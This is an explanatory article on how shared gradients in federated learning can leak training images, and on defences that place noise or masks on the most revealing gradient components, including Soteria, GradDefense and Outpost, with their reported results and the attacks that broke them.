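# Adaptive noise on sensitive gradient components as a privacy defence for federated learning

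## How shared gradients reveal training data, and how noise hides it

Targeted gradient noise is a family of privacy defences for federated learning, which trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. They keep their data and send a central server only numbers that describe how the model should change. An observer can sometimes use those numbers to rebuild the photograph or sentence that a client trained on. Random noise makes this harder but also makes the model worse, so a targeted defence concentrates the noise on the numbers that reveal most about individual inputs and adds little to the rest.

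Federated learning began at Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* as a way to train on what people type and photograph on their phones, which is useful data but too private to upload. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google went on to use it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks have built their own systems.

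Doubts about leakage kept a Swedish pilot from going further, as described in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Two healthcare providers had trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that an attack, though not trivial, could reconstruct another participant's data.

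### What a client sends

A neural network's parameters are a long list of numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, which measures how the loss changes as that parameter changes. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

A round of federated learning starts when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. In the simplest version, FedSGD, client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its own data and returns it. The server weights each gradient by the client's share of all the examples, $n_k/n$, and takes one step of size $\eta$, the learning rate:

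$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Phones upload slowly, so McMahan and colleagues wanted each client to do more work between uploads. In their main method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a client takes many gradient steps on its own copy of the model before it reports back. A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps. For 600 examples, 20 passes and batches of 50, that is 240 steps. FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. After its last step, the client sends a model update, usually the difference between its final and starting parameters, according to the overview *Federated Learning* (2021).

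For someone trying to recover the data, an update is a messier object than a gradient. A gradient depends on the client's data and on parameters that the server knows, because the server chose them. An update adds up many gradients, and the client computed all but the first at parameter values that the server never sees. (A client that takes a single step gains nothing from this: its update is the gradient times $-\eta$.)

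McMahan and colleagues expected updates to contain much less information than the raw data, and mathematically they can never contain more. But according to a footnote in the same paper, if a model takes word counts as input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

Some newer systems no longer send gradients. In the one Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and sealed hardware on the server side computes the gradients. Gradient leakage is a problem for the original design, in which the client sends a gradient or an update.

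### Why some components give away more

The word-count case has a close relative in ordinary neural networks. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a constant, the bias: $z = w \cdot x + b$. Write $d$ for the output error, the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = d\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = d.$$

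The client sends both the weight gradient and the bias gradient, and dividing the first by the second returns the input. For a two-pixel image $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ and an output error of $d = 0.5$, the weight gradient is $(0.1, 0.4)$ and the bias gradient is $0.5$. Dividing them gives $(0.2, 0.8)$, which is the image.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) warned early on that shared gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. *SSGD* (2020) credits the same group with the single-neuron derivation. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) then proved that the derivation works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, provided some output error is nonzero.

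Clients normally average gradients over a batch, which blurs the recovered image. If the batch also contains a second image, $(0.6, 0.4)$, with an output error of $0.3$, the average weight gradient is $(0.14, 0.26)$ and the average bias gradient is $0.4$. The division then returns $(0.35, 0.65)$, a blend of the two images weighted five to three by their errors. If the second image's error were $-0.3$, the division would return $(-0.4, 1.4)$, which is outside the range of valid pixel values.

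The blur is uneven, though, so one neuron's gradient can expose an image while its neighbour's gives only a blurred mixture. Many networks use neurons that switch off when their weighted sum is negative, and a neuron that is off for an image has zero output error for that image. If the second image leaves the neuron off, the quotient is again exactly $(0.2, 0.8)$, despite the averaging. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that recovery is exact when only one image in the batch activates the neuron.

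The recovered input is the image itself only in the first layer. In later layers, it is a set of features that the earlier layers have extracted. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across the picture, and the division does not work on those layers. Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, measured leakage layer by layer, using six datasets and four well-known models, and found that fully connected layers usually held the most private information.

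### Matching gradients

An attacker who cannot divide can search. The method goes back to Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker fills a dummy image $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random numbers, runs them through the model and computes the gradient that they would produce. Next comes a comparison with the gradient $g$ that the client really sent. The attacker changes the dummy image and label slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the search is for

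$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \rVert^2 .$$

When the gradients match, the dummy image is usually close to the private one. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, and sentences nearly word for word from the gradients of the language model BERT. Some of their experimental conditions made the attack easier. The image networks had random, untrained weights, and the team replaced the usual activation function with a smooth one because the search needs second derivatives.

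Geiping and colleagues got the attack to work on deep, trained networks by changing the measure of distance. They reasoned that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image. So they compared directions only, using cosine distance:

$$\min_{x'} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x', y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y) \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

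The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. It mattered little in their tests, where dropping it reduced image quality by less than 0.2 decibels. Going back to squared distance reduced quality by about 5 decibels.

The core of the method has hardly changed since, as Valadi and colleagues note, but attackers differ considerably in what they know beforehand. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the cosine attack relied on knowing the labels and the averages and variances that the private batch produces inside the network. Clients need not share those statistics, and without them the attack on a single high-resolution photograph returned nothing recognisable.

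An attacker targeting a FedAvg update simulates the client's whole local training run on dummy data and compares the resulting update with the client's. Geiping and colleagues reported that even 100 local steps did not impede reconstruction of a single image on an untrained network. Guo and colleagues were less successful. After one local pass in batches of 16, their reconstructions averaged 0.51 on a similarity score where 1 means identical, provided the attacker knew the client's training settings. An attacker who treated the update as a plain gradient scored 0.15.

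*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the attacks have since spread to large batches, text and leakage over many rounds. Some attackers now train a network to invert the gradients. Researchers still disagree about how much real training settings weaken these attacks.

### Judging a reconstruction

Most papers measure success with scores that compare the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ with the original $x$. Mean squared error averages the squared difference over all $n$ pixels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

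$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. For pixels between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.001 gives 30. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ between them, with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to keep the fraction stable:

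$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

Identical images have an SSIM of 1. Low PSNR, low SSIM and high mean squared error indicate better protection. Some papers also report LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a trained network. As with mean squared error, a higher LPIPS indicates better protection.

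These numbers don't measure whether a person could recognise the picture. Shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels by one place makes every pixel wrong and gives a PSNR of 0, although the pattern looks the same. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions of small photographs showed a similar mismatch. Those from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one but scored lower, at 14 decibels against 20. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) calls mean squared error inadequate for detecting leaks and proposes a different measure. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on looking at the pictures, rather than on scores, to judge attacks that generate a picture of the right kind of thing without the original pixels.

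An average can also hide serious leaks of individual images. When Geiping and colleagues attacked a batch of 100 images, most of the results were unrecognisable, but they could show five in which the subject was visible. Suppose 95 images are reconstructed at 8 decibels and five at 20. The average is 8.6, which looks safe even though five people have lost their privacy. Researchers testing a defence therefore need to report its worst cases as well as its mean.

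### Uniform noise and its price

The obvious remedy is to add noise to the gradient before sending it. Uniform Gaussian noise adds an independent random draw from the same bell curve to each coordinate: $\tilde{g} = g + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$. Zhu and colleagues tested it at several strengths on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes.

| Variance of the noise | Accuracy | Did the attack still work? |
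|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with artefacts |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | No |

Noise protected the training data only at a strength that reduced accuracy by 31 percentage points. These figures come from one early attack and one training setup, but they explain why people looked for a better defence than adding the same amount of noise to every gradient component.

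Trial and error also gives no guarantee against the next attack. Differential privacy (DP) does give one, of a particular kind. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

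$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, including one person's record makes any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. An observer who sees the result therefore learns little about that record, regardless of what else they know or what attack they try.

To achieve this for a computed quantity, one first finds its DP sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that a single record could change it. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, it is then enough to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this standard deviation is almost ten times the sensitivity.

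Gradients have no natural upper limit, so Abadi and colleagues impose one by clipping. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and shortens any that is longer than a threshold $C$. It then adds up the results, adds noise in proportion to $C$ and divides by the batch size:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

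The model then takes an ordinary step along $-\tilde{g}$. Each step adds to the privacy loss, and an accounting method tracks the total. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, 10,000 steps with $\sigma = 4$ and 1% of the data per step give $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$. Computing a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of the algorithm, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

Clipping on its own hides very little. In the two-pixel example, the gradient was $(0.1, 0.4)$ for the weights and $0.5$ for the bias, with a total length of about 0.65. Clipping it to 0.3 shrinks every entry by the same factor, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient still returns $(0.2, 0.8)$. The noise hides the data, and clipping limits the gradient's length so that we can determine how much noise is enough.

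To protect against a curious server, the client has to add noise before anything leaves the device. *Differential Privacy*, in the documentation for the open-source federated learning toolkit Flower, describes two ways to do this. The client can run DP-SGD during local training, which protects single examples, or add noise once to the finished update, which can protect everything the client contributed if the whole update is clipped. With loose privacy settings, an attacker may still be able to recover training images. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning*, argue that fixed noise settings can leave training open to gradient attacks unless chosen carefully, and that they add unnecessary noise late in training.

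Cryptographic defences protect updates without adding noise. With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up the clients' updates without decrypting them, an approach Phong and colleagues built in 2017. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Both can take a lot of resources to set up, and Huang and colleagues point out that under secure aggregation a curious server can still attack the sum.

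### Two meanings of sensitivity

The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. DP sensitivity is a worst case over every possible record. After clipping, it equals $C$ for adding or removing one example, regardless of what the picture shows or which layer is most exposed.

Input sensitivity measures how much a gradient component changes when the input changes slightly, for a particular input and a particular state of the model. It is the size of the Jacobian $\partial g / \partial x$, the table of derivatives of every gradient entry with respect to every pixel. In the two-pixel example, if the output error stays at 0.5, each weight gradient changes by half as much as its pixel does. In *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning* (2020), Mo and colleagues used the Jacobian to compare layers, after correcting for their size. This gave them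 a check on leakage that does not depend on any one attack, and they reported that dropout and differential privacy worked better on the more sensitive layers.

A client can calculate input sensitivity from its own data and use it to judge where noise might help most. This does not provide a differential privacy guarantee, because the calculation does not bound sensitivity for records the client does not hold. The noise pattern also depends on private data, so a formal proof must account for what the pattern reveals.

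To see how the placement of noise matters, suppose a hundred neurons in a wider layer receive the same image. One has an output error of 0.5, the other 99 have output errors of 0.01, and the attacker knows these values. Each neuron gives the attacker an estimate of each pixel, with an uncertainty equal to the standard deviation of the noise divided by that neuron's output error. The attacker combines all hundred estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the noise has the same standard deviation of 0.05 on every gradient component, the combined uncertainty is about 0.10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the image is still recognisable.

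If the total variance stays the same but the noise level is 0.29 on the strong neuron and 0.041 on each of the others, the uncertainty rises to about 0.34. With 0.49 on the strong neuron and 0.01 on each of the others, it falls back to 0.10, because the weak neurons together now reveal the pixel. The same total noise can therefore protect more than three times as well as before, or no better, depending on how it is distributed. In a real network, the client first has to estimate which components are strong.

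## Soteria and GradDefense: measuring how strongly the gradient depends on the input

Soteria and GradDefense were among the first defences to identify which parts of a gradient leak information before altering it. Both use derivatives with respect to the training image, which the client can calculate because it holds the image. Soteria modifies the gradient of one fully connected layer, while GradDefense adds noise across all the layers.

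### The leak that Soteria targets

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, proposed the defence now known as Soteria. They began with a claim about where leakage comes from. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, the data representation $r$. A fully connected layer multiplies that list by a weight matrix, $b = Wr$. For a single image, the gradient of the weights is a column times a row:

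$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\, r^{\mathsf T}$$

As in the single-neuron case, each row of the layer's weight gradient is the layer's input scaled by one neuron's output error. Averaging over a batch mixes the inputs from different images, but images of different classes tend to leave their features in different rows, and a phone or hospital often holds only a few classes. Each row then contains features mostly from one class, so an observer can recover an average representation for each class.

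Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated 100 devices, each with 20 images from each of two classes. When the devices made one pass over their data in batches of 32, the inferred representations correlated with the true ones at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three fully connected layers. After ten passes the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82. It fell to between 0.18 and 0.48 when the classes were spread evenly over the devices.

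Sun and colleagues then ran the gradient-matching attack of Zhu and colleagues on different parts of the gradient. The attack failed with only the convolutional layers' gradients, but with only the inferred representations it rebuilt the picture about as well as with the whole gradient. These results support the claim that the representation is enough for an attack, and they show that one early attack failed without gradients from the fully connected layers. They don't establish Sun and colleagues' broader conclusion that the representation is the essential cause of leakage.

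### From a small change to a mask

If the representation gives the image away, the client can send a false one. It should differ from the true representation as little as possible, so that the model still learns, but lead an attacker to a very different picture. Sun and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{r'} \lVert X - X' \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r - r' \rVert_0 \le \epsilon$$

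where $X$ is the true image and $X'$ is the one that an attacker would rebuild from the altered representation $r'$. The constraint counts changed entries, so the client may alter at most $\epsilon$ features, by any amount.

Solving this directly would mean running an attack for every candidate $r'$. Instead, Sun and colleagues assume that the early layers are invertible and that small changes have proportional effects. Each feature then gets a score:

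$$s_i = \lVert r_i \, (\nabla_X r_i)^{-1} \rVert_2$$

The client sets the $\epsilon$ features with the highest scores to zero.

The derivative $\nabla_X r_i$ is a list of slopes, one per pixel. The usual inverse of such a list has length one divided by the length of the original, so the score is the feature's size divided by the steepness of its response to the image. A feature with value 2 and steepness 4 scores 0.5, while one with value 1 and steepness 0.5 scores 2, so Soteria removes the second before the first.

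Soteria scores the second feature higher even though it responds less to the image. An attacker who sees a zero where the feature was 1 has to find an image that would produce the zero, and because the slope is so shallow, that image lies far from the true one. Soteria's score therefore rises as the derivative shrinks, whereas input sensitivity, the measure introduced earlier for gradient components, rises with the derivative.

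The client uses the altered representation $r'$ only in the formula for the defended layer's weight gradient, where it replaces $r$. It runs the network on the true features and computes every other gradient as usual. Each zero in $r'$ sets a whole column of that weight gradient to zero. In the two-pixel example, masking the second entry changes the weight gradient from $(0.1, 0.4)$ to $(0.1, 0)$, so dividing by the bias gradient of $0.5$ gives $(0.2, 0)$ instead of $(0.2, 0.8)$.

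Soteria always produces the same mask for the same image and model. It removes information, whereas later defences in this family add random noise.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to a lower bound on the distance between the true image and the reconstruction:

$$\lVert X - X' \rVert_p \ge \frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert_p}{\lVert \nabla_X f \rVert_p}$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network before the defended layer. The bound assumes that $f$ is invertible, but ordinary networks rarely are, because many activation functions turn every negative value into zero and pooling layers discard detail. The bound also applies only to an attacker who rebuilds the image from $r'$, but the client also sends the gradients of all the other layers. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, a 2022 study of attacks on such defences, states that Soteria does not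 provide provable privacy protection.

### Soteria's results in 2020

Sun and colleagues compared Soteria with uniform Gaussian and Laplace noise, and with gradient pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the whole gradient to zero. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, spread over 100 devices with two classes each. The attacks targeted one image at a time, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

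At settings that made the reconstructions unrecognisable, Soteria lost no accuracy, while the other defences lost up to 6% against Zhu and colleagues' attack and up to 9% against the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. Soteria also raised the mean squared error of the reconstructions to as much as 160 times what the alternatives achieved, without any loss of accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 example, the picture became unrecognisable once Soteria had masked 50% to 60% of the defended layer's gradient, whereas it was still recognisable after pruning had removed 80% of the entire gradient.

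Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the small loss of accuracy. Soteria leaves the convolutional layers alone, so the model keeps learning to extract features, and the masked features mostly have little to do with the classification. They also prove that federated averaging still converges under the defence, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks do not have. The accompanying experiment uses logistic regression, a much simpler model.

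The privacy results depended on how strong the attacks were. The cosine attack ran for 120 iterations and treated the masked gradient as if it were genuine. Zhu and colleagues had found that ordinary pruning hid the images when it removed more than 70% of the gradient, but Huang and colleagues warned that a threshold set against weaker attacks might not hold against better ones.

### Ignoring the defended layer

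Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, broke Soteria with a small change to the cosine attack. Their attacker drops the defended layer's gradient and matches the gradients of all the other layers. An attacker who does not know which layer the client has defended can repeat the attack for each layer. The share of entries that Soteria masks makes no difference, because the attacker discards the whole layer.

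The attack works because Soteria uses the false representation only for the defended layer's gradient. Every other layer's gradient comes from the true features, so the next fully connected layer's gradient still exposes that layer's input, which the defended layer computed from the unaltered representation.

Balunović and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They applied Soteria to the largest layer, which held about 80% of the network's weights, and masked 80% of that layer's gradient. They attacked single CIFAR-10 images during the first ten epochs of training, with 4,000 iterations per image. The reconstructions were almost perfect early in training, and after ten training steps the first 40 looked very close to the originals. Moving the defence to the second-largest layer did not stop the attack.

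The layer sizes make this less surprising. The defended layer connects 5,184 features to 2,000 neurons, and the next layer connects those to 1,000 more. Without the defended layer's gradient, the attacker still has about two million gradient entries from which to determine an image of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

The test has limits. Balunović and colleagues trained the network without Soteria and applied the defence only to the gradients they attacked, which saved time. Reconstruction generally became harder as training went on. They accept that deleting a large layer weakens the attack, and they chose a network with a second large layer because they think one layer rarely holds most of the weights. A network with a single fully connected layer would leave the attacker with only convolutional gradients, and Sun and colleagues' own attack failed in that case. But that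 attack was an early one, so its failure is weak evidence that such a network is safe.

Soteria's protection also varies with the kind of image. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) reports that Soteria protects colour images from the medical dataset EyePACS well, but greyscale chest X-rays less well by most measures. It suggests that a colour image gives the attacker more to search for and that Soteria can disturb the relationship between the colour channels. X-rays also have higher contrast, which may produce larger gradients and so help the attacker.

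### The best possible attacker

Balunović and colleagues arrived at their attack by asking what the best possible attacker would do. Suppose the attacker succeeds if the reconstruction lies within a distance $\delta$ of the true image. Having seen the gradient $g$, the attacker should choose the point whose surroundings are most likely to contain that image:

$$\hat{x}(g) = \arg\max_{x_0} \int_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta} p(g \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

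The term $p(x)$ describes how plausible an image is before the attacker sees any gradient. The term $p(g \mid x)$ describes the defence, giving the probability that a client holding image $x$ would send $g$. If the client adds Gaussian noise, gradients close to the true one are likely and distant ones unlikely. The framework assumes that the attacker knows the defence, because otherwise the client would be relying on keeping its method secret.

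Nobody can compute this integral for real photographs, so the practical version starts from a random image and adjusts it to increase $\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)$, averaged over a few points near the current guess. Earlier attacks are special cases of this procedure. If the noise is Gaussian and all images are equally plausible, it reduces to the squared-distance attack of Zhu and colleagues. The attack of Geiping and colleagues corresponds to a different assumption about the noise and a preference for smooth images.

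An attacker who assumes the wrong defence does worse, and a test result can then flatter the defence. Balunović and colleagues measured this with two defences whose probabilities they could write down exactly. One added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other first set a random half of the gradient to zero and then added the same noise. To make the comparison fair, they searched hundreds of settings for each attack. These are the average PSNRs, in decibels, over 100 CIFAR-10 images:

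| Defence | Training steps | Attack matched to the defence | Squared distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.53 |
| Pruning and noise | 0 | 20.73 | 16.60 | 18.73 |
| Noise | 500 | 17.94 | 18.64 | 18.34 |
| Pruning and noise | 500 | 18.67 | 15.61 | 16.74 |

On an untrained network, pruning adds about 5 decibels of protection against the squared-distance attack and about 1 against the matched attack. After 500 steps, the matched attack does slightly better with pruning than without it. The results differ because the squared-distance attack treats a value near zero as evidence that the true gradient was small there, while the matched attack allows for the possibility that the client deleted the entry.

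Ignoring Soteria's layer is a rough version of the same idea, since the attacker gives no weight to the part of the gradient that the defence has falsified. If a defence disturbs each layer independently, the evidence from the layers simply adds up:

$$\log p(g \mid x) = \sum_l \log p(g_l \mid x)$$

Changing one layer changes only one term of this sum. However much the client disturbs that layer, the other terms still favour the true image, and the attacker can rule out any image that would have produced a different gradient in an unaltered layer. Defending one layer can therefore protect the image only to the extent that the rest of the gradient fails to identify it. The hundred-neuron example had the same weakness when most of the noise was on one neuron.

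Given this result, a convincing test of a defence needs a well-tuned adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Balunović and colleagues also want tests to cover all of training, because a defence that works on a finished model may fail in the first rounds.

### GradDefense: noise in every layer

*Protect Privacy from Gradient Leakage Attack in Federated Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022), presented at the computer networking conference INFOCOM, introduces GradDefense. The defence measures how sensitive the gradient is to the training input, divides the gradient into slices and perturbs slices across all layers. An attacker therefore can't fall back on a set of unperturbed layers, as they can with Soteria. A further step compensates for the resulting loss of accuracy.

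Sensitivity here means input sensitivity, the derivative of the gradient with respect to the image. In the hundred-neuron example, measuring it immediately identifies the strong neuron.

The rule that sets each neuron's noise from its sensitivity matters as much as the sensitivity measurement. Noise proportional to sensitivity did no better than uniform noise, but noise proportional to the square root of sensitivity raised the attacker's uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.34.

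Slicing also gives up some protection. Suppose the client groups the hundred neurons into ten slices of ten and uses one noise level per slice. The strong neuron shares its slice with nine weak ones, which now get more noise than they need. With the same total variance, the best noise levels are about 0.13 on that slice and 0.03 on the others, which gives an uncertainty of 0.20. That is twice the uncertainty from uniform noise but well below the 0.34 from setting the noise separately for each neuron. However, the client has only ten noise levels to set instead of a hundred, and the reduction is far larger in a real network.

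Compensation can also affect privacy. If the client calculates the correction from the noisy gradient alone, the attacker learns nothing extra, because the attacker could have done the same calculation. If the calculation also uses the clean gradient, the correction may restore some of the information that the noise removed.

### Why both defences are slow

Ordinary training needs the derivatives of one number, the loss, so a single backward pass through the network computes them all, however many parameters there are. Soteria needs the derivatives of every feature in the representation, and each feature requires its own backward pass through the early layers. Software can run many of these passes in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the total computation.

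In the network that Balunović and colleagues attacked, the defended layer receives 5,184 features. Soteria would therefore need 5,184 backward passes for each image, or about 166,000 for a batch of 32, in addition to the one that training needs. Sun and colleagues' algorithm repeats this for every image in every local batch, because the features and their slopes change whenever the weights do. The slopes for one image take up about 16 million numbers.

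The problem is worse for larger images. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the number of features grows in proportion, the table of slopes becomes about 2,400 times as large.

GradDefense measures how sensitive the gradient is to the input, so it needs second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. The same network has about 12.4 million parameters, so a complete table of their gradients' sensitivity to 3,072 pixel values would hold 38 billion numbers for each image. A client has to use summaries instead, such as one value per slice or layer, and even those require differentiating through a backward pass. The estimates also go out of date as the weights change, so the client must keep recalculating them during local training.

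The extra computation matters most on the devices federated learning was meant for, such as phones, which have little computing power to spare. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) warns that this overhead can make sensitivity measures impractical for choosing which parts of a gradient to encrypt. Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, report much less overhead for their defence, Outpost, which estimates risk from the spread of the model's weights and uses Fisher information to decide where to add noise.

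## Outpost: noise guided by gradient size and the spread of weights

Outpost keeps its overhead low by using only the model's weights and the gradient, which the client already has during ordinary training. It does not measure how the gradient responds to the image, so it needs no extra backward passes. Wang and colleagues presented the defence in 2023 and published an extended version in 2024. They think gradient inversion is far weaker in real federated learning than in most published experiments, and that a light defence is therefore enough.

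### How Outpost alters a gradient

Outpost works inside the client's local training. After each batch, the client has an average gradient and decides at random whether to alter it before taking the step. It always alters the gradient at the first step. At any later step $i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \beta i}, \qquad \beta = 0.1,$$

which is 83% at step 2, 50% at step 10 and 11% at step 80. Wang and colleagues let the probability fall because they found that updates reveal less after many local steps, and leaving some gradients alone saves time and accuracy. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment a client takes 80 steps, so the expected number of altered steps is

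$$1 + \sum_{i=2}^{80} \frac{1}{1 + 0.1 i} \approx 21.6,$$

or about 22 of the 80.

When the client alters a gradient, it treats each layer separately. It first calculates the layer's risk $r_l$, the variance of its weights. It then prunes the layer's gradient by setting the smallest 80% of entries to zero. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.8\,r_l$ to the 40% of entries with the highest Fisher information.

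Wang and colleagues based their risk measure on something they noticed in the code for several well-known attacks. These programs overwrite the network's initial weights with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, draws its default weights from a much narrower range. The attacks worked better with the wider range, so the team treated the spread of a layer's weights as a sign of how much its gradient leaks. The measure depends only on the model, so two clients with the same weights add noise of the same strength, even if one holds an image that is much easier to reconstruct.

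Fisher information here concerns the model's parameters, and Outpost uses it to pick out the ones that matter most to the model. The usual approximation, the empirical Fisher information of parameter $j$, averages the squares of that parameter's gradient over $m$ examples:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{ij}^2$$

Outpost calculates the Fisher information from a gradient that the client has already averaged over the batch, so the sum has only one term and $F_j = \bar{g}_j^{\,2}$. Squaring does not change the order of absolute values, so the 40% of entries with the highest Fisher information are the 40% with the largest absolute values.

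Squaring gradients before averaging them can rank parameters differently from averaging first. Suppose one parameter has gradients of 1 and −1 on two images, and another has a gradient of 0.2 on both. Squaring first gives scores of 1 and 0.04, while averaging first gives 0 and 0.04, which reverses the ranking. Averaging first may do little harm to privacy, since the observer also sees only averages. It means the client doesn't have to compute a separate gradient for every example, which is the slowest part of DP-SGD.

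Some evidence suggests that the size of a gradient entry is a reasonable guide to leakage. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, measured the input sensitivity of each gradient entry in the last layer of a small image classifier. Over 100 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between sensitivity and size was 0.74. Their attack also worked about as well with only the largest 20% of the gradient's entries as with all of them, but very poorly with only the smallest 20%.

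Outpost prunes gradient entries and adds noise according to their size, so the largest 20% of a layer's entries keep their true values with noise added. The next 20% contain only noise, and the remaining 60% are zero.

Pruning is essential to this design because it removes the neurons that receive no noise. In the hundred-neuron example, noise on 40 neurons would otherwise leave 60 untouched, and the attacker could recover the pixel exactly from any one of them. If the client prunes those 60 and spreads the same total noise variance as before evenly over the other 40, the attacker's uncertainty is about 0.16, compared with 0.10 for uniform noise and 0.34 for the best placement.

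Outpost has no differential privacy guarantee. The server learns nothing new from the strength of the noise, since at the first step it can calculate that strength from the weights it sent. But the choice of which entries receive noise depends on the private gradient.

### Accuracy and training time

Wang and colleagues measured how Outpost affected training on LeNet, a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They used CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, and divided each among 100 clients with different mixes of data. Each client had 500 CIFAR-10 images or 1,128 EMNIST images. In every round, the server picked ten clients, which made five passes over their data in batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.01. Training lasted 100 rounds on EMNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10.

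Outpost reduced accuracy by 3.28% on EMNIST and 2.19% on CIFAR-10, and lengthened training by 3.54% and 1.47%. Soteria and GradDefense made training about ten times as long. The graphs that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 suggest an even larger gap, since the EMNIST time axis ends at about 600 seconds for the fast runs and 40,000 seconds for the slow ones.

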